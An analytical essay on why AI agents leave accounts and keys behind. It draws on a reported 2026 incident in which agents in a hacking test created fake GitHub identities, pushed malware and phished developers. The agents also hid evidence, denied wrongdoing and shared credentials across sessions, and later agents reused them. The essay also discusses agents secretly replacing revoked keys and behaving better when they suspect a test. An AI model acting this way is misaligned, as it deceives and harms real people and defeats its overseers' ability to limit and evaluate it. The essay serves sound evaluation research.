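Suppose a developer trains an agent on one task at a time and gives it a score of 1 for a working website. Closing the accounts it no longer needs takes extra steps, which lower the score by 0.01. If nothing after the task affects the score, an agent that closes them gets 0.99 and one that leaves them open gets 1. Training then slightly favours leaving accounts open, even though no later use of them earned any reward. An agent concerned only with the current task can therefore leave resources behind without having a goal of keeping them.

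Now suppose the developer trains the agent on a long project in which accounts carry over from one task to the next. If ten later tasks each gain 0.05 from the account, perhaps because the agent doesn't have to set it up again, keeping it is worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, plus the 0.01 saved by not cleaning up. The benefit shrinks if the agent gives less weight to later tasks. In the table, each task counts for a fixed fraction of the one before it, starting from the current task.

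| Weight of each task relative to the one before | Value of keeping the account for ten later tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The two agents leave the same account open, but they respond differently to a penalty. If the developer deducts 0.05 for each unnecessary account, the short-sighted agent does better by closing it. The agent that gives full weight to all ten later tasks still gains 0.46 by keeping it, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.51 to change that. Making accounts easier to replace also weakens the incentive to keep them. If the loss from setting up a new one were only 0.005 per task, keeping the old one would be worth 0.05 over the ten tasks.

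Some goals end with the task. In Gallow's example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. But a goal can be less limited than it sounds. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on gathering resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. Similarly, an agent asked to deliver a working website can stop at delivery, but if its task is to make sure the website keeps working, it has a reason to keep its access.

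*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts, an agent that wants to have 32 paperclips promotes its goal even by checking the count for the thousandth time. If the increase has to be large enough to matter, the agent can stop much sooner.

### Why stopping the session doesn't settle it

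In Omohundro's chess example, the robot loses everything it cares about when it is switched off. The 2019 theorems similarly treat shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Both therefore predict that agents will resist shutdown. An agent that works in sessions is in a different position, because its accounts and keys outlast the session and a later session can use them.

An agent might have goals that reach beyond the session and still let someone end the session without resisting. Bostrom points out that software agents that can copy themselves exactly may have little reason to protect a particular copy, and that keeping the same goals may matter more to them. Such an agent could save a key where the next session will look for it, then stop as soon as someone asks. A test that checked only whether the agent stopped when asked would miss the saved key.

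A key that an agent leaves behind by accident works as well as one it leaves on purpose, so the person responsible has to revoke it either way. The motive matters more for deciding what to do about the agent. Better instructions may be enough for one that forgets to clean up, but not for one that is trying to keep access its principal wants to remove.

### Four explanations for a leftover account

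Suppose Maya's agent finishes her website and leaves several things behind.

A task may require accounts and credentials that outlast it. A website, for example, can't stay online without its hosting account or load its data without its database key. Keeping these isn't power-seeking, even if they last for years.

Neglect is another possibility. The agent tried a second hosting company, ran into a problem and went back to the first. It never closed the second account because nothing in its instructions or training gave it a reason to. This counts as seeking power in the technical sense, because the agent has more options than if it had closed the account, but not in the ordinary sense.

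The agent may also have kept a key for convenience. The key lets it publish changes to Maya's website, and she will probably ask for some. Keeping it is good service if she agreed, but it becomes a mild form of power-seeking if she didn't and the key gives access to much more than her website, because the agent is then keeping broad access in case it proves useful.

Finally, the agent may have a reason to resist limits. It creates a second key and saves it where Maya is unlikely to look, so that it can keep working if she revokes the first. Omohundro and Bostrom worry about this kind of case. Having a goal that her restrictions would interfere with is enough to give the agent this reason, even if it doesn't dislike Maya or care about its own survival.

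More than one explanation can apply to the same account, and the explanation can change. One session might neglect to close an account, and another might find it a month later and use it to get around a spending limit.

### Evidence that would separate them

The most informative tests change one thing at a time and check whether the agent still leaves the account in place after the task. The table shows what to look for.

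| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The task needed it | The result stops working without it | The result works just as well without it |
| Neglect | The agent closes it when reminded, or when closing takes no effort | The agent takes extra steps to keep it |
| Convenience for later work | The agent records it openly, and closes it when told there will be no later work | The agent keeps it even though it would be no use for later work |
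| A reason to resist limits | The agent keeps more when doing so would help it get around a limit, hides what it kept, or replaces access that it knows someone removed on purpose | The agent reports everything and gives it up when asked |

Convenience and resistance to being cut off are the hardest motives to tell apart, because an agent that expects more work has an ordinary reason to keep its access. A good experiment would compare two kinds of spare credential that are equally useful for later work, only one of which would let the agent continue after its principal had cut it off. If the agent kept that kind much more often, convenience couldn't explain the difference.

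Clear instructions also make the evidence easier to interpret. If nobody has told the agent what to do with an account, it could leave the account open for almost any reason. If Maya has told it to close every account except the one that hosts her site, and it leaves another open, it may still have neglected the task, but a single reminder should fix that. An agent that replaces a revoked key may think the old one is broken, unless Maya has told it that she revoked the key on purpose.

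*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with harmful long-term goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore weaker evidence of harmless goals than it seems, and a tester should also examine what agents leave behind when they have no particular reason to expect a check. The agent's own explanation is worth reading but can't show whether it left something behind on purpose, since a language model can produce a sensible reason for something it did by accident.

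Secretly replacing a revoked key can be much stronger evidence that an agent has a reason to resist limits than leaving an unnecessary account open. As a made-up example, suppose one agent in 100 has such a reason. These agents leave an unnecessary account open after 90% of tasks, and the others do so after 60%. Finding one such account raises the chance that the agent has a reason to resist limits from 1% to only about 1.5%. But suppose half of the agents with such a reason would secretly replace a key that they knew someone had revoked on purpose, and only one in 1,000 of the others would. Catching an agent doing that would raise the chance from 1% to about 83%.

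## Testing whether agents acquire or keep more than they need

An agent may leave no spare accounts behind because it has no use for them or because it can't complete the sign-up. Tests therefore need to measure ability and inclination separately. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, distinguishes what models can do from whether they misbehave when they have the opportunity.

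### What agents are able to acquire

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested four agents on 12 tasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up an agent on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They ran on models from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

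AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) covers the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet without help. One of its four areas is obtaining resources, such as money and computing power. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups, and in its main score a model passes a task if it succeeds in any of ten tries. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled to pass "know your customer" identity checks.

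Scoring sign-ups by whether an agent succeeds at least once in ten tries is reasonable, because a failed attempt usually sets the agent back little and it may need only one account. But if each try is independent, an agent with only a 6.7% chance of success per try has an even chance of passing.

In July 2026, agents opened accounts with real companies during a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the notes of one agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to those notes, GitHub immediately suspended the first two accounts the agent opened, but the third kept working. Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, registered with several internet infrastructure companies. These cases don't give a success rate, but they show more about recent models than a score from early 2025 does.

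### The July 2026 incident

Both agents were taking part in a hacking exercise in which each agent had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. AISI was comparing two such networks and tested seven models over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs, targeting real people and organisations.

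| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't, because each had only about nine runs. A model that took unsanctioned actions in 3% of runs would have a 76% chance of taking none in nine.

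In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistakenly treated a public software project as connected to the exercise. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a code change containing hidden malware. Then it opened a second account, posing as a different person, and used it to endorse the change. It also emailed the project's developers under made-up names.

When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It also rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning in which it plans to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account, so that the support will look independent. The agent also considered starting again under a new identity. The project's maintainer refused the change, and AISI found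 no evidence of real-world harm.

#### The conditions of the test

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public versions of the models. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't say how the agents could use the internet. They also told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

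In some runs, AISI gave the agent the wrong task instructions, which made the exercise look impossible without going beyond its scope. This may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with the right instructions used them too.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier read the instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). That is a fair criticism of the rules on internet access, but a list of networks to attack is hard to read as permission to attack a stranger's software project. AISI's later experiments also suggest that clearer rules would have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

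AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. However, OpenAI agents also tried to open accounts with outside services during research tasks in 2026, so this behavior isn't limited to hacking exercises.

### Accounts and credentials that other runs used

AISI ran its agents in separate sessions, but some of them found each other through GitHub. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and other material it had left behind, and AISI confirms that later agents found and used them. According to The Record, agents shared credentials, and one wrote rules telling the others how to avoid using up a shared request limit and asking them to share any solutions.

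OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another company's agent had left where anyone could read it, and used it while trying to find out whether a computer in the simulated network was contacting GitHub. The other agent was presumably running Mythos 5, the only other model that took unsanctioned actions. OpenAI presents the incident as one of AISI's findings. AISI's public summary confirms that agents reused accounts but doesn't mention the token.

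GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside companies that help computers find and reach each other over the internet. OpenAI doesn't give a number, but Noqta, a secondary source, says there were six. The agent used one of these services to put a server online as part of its attack on the simulated network, but the attack didn't work.

The token worked even though the agent that used it came from a different company and had no memory of the session that produced it.

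### Which explanation fits

An agent may acquire or keep something because the task requires it, or because the agent neglects to clean up, expects later work, or has a reason to resist limits. AISI concludes that the agents in July were trying to complete their assigned task.

This fits the fake accounts well. Mythos 5 used one to propose the malicious code and another to endorse it, and AISI doesn't describe any use for them beyond the exercise. Starting again under a new identity would come closer to resisting limits, since the agent would have replaced an identity that people no longer trusted. But those people were strangers on GitHub, not the researchers who had set the task. AISI also found that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

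The incident doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have closed its accounts after finding the flag. AISI stopped every remaining run within an hour of raising the alarm, so the agents it interrupted had no chance to clean up.

The agent wrote the instructions for reusing accounts on purpose, so neglect can't explain them. They kept the accounts useful for later sessions. But those sessions were working on the same exercise, and the offer to collaborate could have helped the first agent finish its own task. Leaving accounts for agents doing unrelated work would have been much stronger evidence that it sought resources for their own sake.

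OpenAI doesn't say whether the first agent published the token by mistake, which would be neglect, or shared it deliberately to help other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's reason for using the token is clearer, since it was looking for a way into the simulated network.

If GPT-5.6 Sol did register with six companies to put one server online, it may have acquired more accounts than it needed, or it may have tried one company after another until something worked. It would help to know whether the first account already worked when the agent opened the others. If so, the later registrations suggest that the agent was acquiring spares rather than persisting after failures.

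OpenAI found a similar mixture in a separate incident in July 2026, in which its models broke into the AI model host Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the models also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. For the attack, they used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. They only read the other two, which played no part in the break-in and which the task evidently didn't need. However, looking inside an account once is different from keeping access to it for later.

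### Replaying the incident

AISI's follow-up investigation tested whether Mythos 5 would still attack if it had better evidence that the maintainer was a real person. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, software can replace it with a summary that the agent continues from. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary written in the most serious run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then made as many as 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

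Ten models continued from versions of this summary for up to 50 turns each. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nothing they did reached a real person. Each model had 225 runs, 25 for each even number of further edits from 0 to 16.

The summary included the login details for the agent's working GitHub account. An agent can therefore lose the detailed record of how it got an account and still be able to use the account.

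Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. After about four edits, it usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked. The researchers then added a section with instructions not to attack and to undo what it had already done, and it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer wasn't real. In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use Claude to write code. As the attack went on, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed 25 of these runs and judged that in 18 of them, the new evidence suggested that the maintainer was real.

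Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue. They think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish. Their evidence comes largely from the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reveal why a model acted.

In tests of what agents keep, whether an agent's actions match its answers matters more than the motive. An agent that says it should close an account may still leave it open, so a tester needs to check the account.

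### A hundred similar exercises

To find out whether the problem went beyond one incident, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. It recorded how far each agent went, from investigating an outsider to creating a fake identity to trying to deliver malicious code. It also looked at the main reason each model gave when it stopped before delivering the code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
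|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
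| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so its score may partly reflect a lack of ability. Opus 5.5 stopped mostly because it judged the attack harmful or outside its task.

Getting accounts was one of the practical barriers. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on its plan because it couldn't get an email or GitHub account. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that stop for practical reasons may go further when the obstacles are smaller. If so, making it easier for agents to sign up could also make this kind of attack more common, although the new sign-up routes that identify a person would at least give the service someone to contact.

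Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 11 and tried to deliver malicious code in about 16. Even if those runs didn't overlap, about half of the runs with a fake identity ended without either. Many runs ended before Opus 4.8 could have used an identity, which is a simpler explanation than that it acquired more than the task needed. It reasoned at such length that 153 runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

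#### Why newer models did better

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers and users intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

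Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's assessment, also counts nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in the training explanation, but AISI's data don't rule it out. Where the two assessments agree, they carry slightly less weight than two wholly separate investigations would, because the researchers shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI has given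 the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly said that its tool results were fake. It might behave differently when it believes its actions have real effects.

### What agents leave behind when they stop

The replays also provide some evidence on whether agents clean up. Across the ten models, agents continued the attack in 42% of runs. In the other 58%, they typically left in place the earlier action against the maintainer, a public bug report on the project's page with hidden instructions meant to trick AI coding agents.

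These agents stopped doing harm but didn't undo the harm they believed they had already done. Nobody had told them to undo it in these runs, so neglect is the most likely explanation. The result is only a rough guide to how agents handle accounts and keys, since a public message is a different kind of leftover and the agent wouldn't gain much by keeping it.

After the real incident, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's server setup was taken down when the evaluation ended, but this doesn't show whether anyone closed the accounts used for it.

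RepliBench tests whether an agent can obtain a resource, and AISI's 100 exercises measure how far an agent takes an attack. Neither measures whether an agent revokes its keys and closes its accounts after finishing ordinary work.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A tester could build mock versions of a hosting company, an email provider and a payment company. These would work like real services from the agent's side and record every account, key and payment. The tester could then count what the agent acquired without relying on the agent's own report.

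Each task should have a known minimum. To find it, the tester would complete the task by hand, then remove one resource at a time and check that the task fails without it. Three counts would follow:

- excess acquired = resources the agent obtained − the fewest the task needs
- unneeded leftovers = resources still working at the end − those the result still needs
- reuse rate = leftovers that a later session uses ÷ leftovers it could use

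Suppose an agent has to publish a website with a database. It needs at least one hosting account, one publishing key and one database key. It opens two hosting accounts and creates two publishing keys and one database key, which is two more resources than it needed. The finished website needs only one hosting account and the database key, so if the agent removes nothing, three unneeded resources remain.

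The next day, the tester starts a new session in the same project folder with a different task. If the agent uses one of the three leftovers, the reuse rate is one in three. The tester should also record what each leftover can do and include derived credentials in the counts.

#### What to vary

The counts show how much an agent leaves behind but not why, so the tester would change one condition at a time to find the reason. The table gives invented figures for how often three agents would leave an unneeded publishing key active, if each had a single reason for doing so.

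| Condition | Neglect | Convenience for later work | A reason to resist limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: revoking the key takes ten steps, the agent has no instructions about it, and more work is likely | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Revoking the key takes one command | 15% | 55% | 60% |
| The user says there will be no more work | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| The user asks the agent to revoke unneeded keys | 5% | 5% | 30% |
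| The key would still work if the user cut the agent off | 60% | 60% | 85% |

All three agents behave the same way at baseline, so that result alone would not reveal their reasons. The last condition identifies the agent whose goal is to get around limits, provided the key in that condition is no more useful for ordinary work than the baseline key. A real model may be careless in some runs and plan ahead in others, which would put its results between the columns.

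The tester would need many runs. With 200 runs per condition, a gap of less than about ten percentage points between two rates near 60% could easily be due to chance. That many runs would be enough to detect the fall from 60% to 15%, but confirming a fall from 60% to 55% would take well over 700 per condition.

Another session could test whether the agent secretly replaces a key that it knows the user revoked on purpose. Such replacements may be very rare, and even if none occurred in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

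#### How awareness of the test could distort the results

An agent that suspects a test may clean up more carefully than usual. Suppose it leaves the key working in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing, but in only 10% when it does. The measured rate then depends on how often it becomes suspicious:

measured rate = 60% × share of runs without suspicion + 10% × share with suspicion

| Share of runs in which the agent suspects a test | Measured rate |
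|---|---|
| 2% | 59% |
| 45% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 20% |

A newer model could therefore appear three times as tidy as an older one without behaving any differently in real work.

Correcting for this is difficult because nobody knows exactly how often an agent is suspicious. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of AISI's runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. If a tester measured a rate of 37.5%, the rate without suspicion would be about 38% if the agent was suspicious in 2% of runs, and 60% if it was suspicious in 45%.

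Awareness of the test can also make an agent look worse, because an agent that realises the hosting company is fake has little reason to close its account there. If it recognised the mock services as fake in half its runs, and left the key working in 90% of those and 60% of the others, the measured rate would be 75%. The tester still shouldn't discard the runs in which the agent noticed the test, because a model can also describe a real situation as simulated, as Mythos 5 did with real people in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

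Testers can avoid some of the distortion by making the tasks look like ordinary work and mentioning clean-up only in the runs that test instructions. Waiting a few days before counting leftovers would also help, since the agent or its user may come back to close them.

The best check would be to count leftovers from real work as well. A company could compare the accounts and keys its agents created in their usual jobs with those still in use. Agents seem to doubt their surroundings much less often in real work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. Real jobs can't replace the mock services, because nobody knows the minimum number of accounts and keys they require. But if agents revoke nearly every unneeded key in the test and hardly any at work, the test is probably measuring how they behave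 when they think someone is watching.
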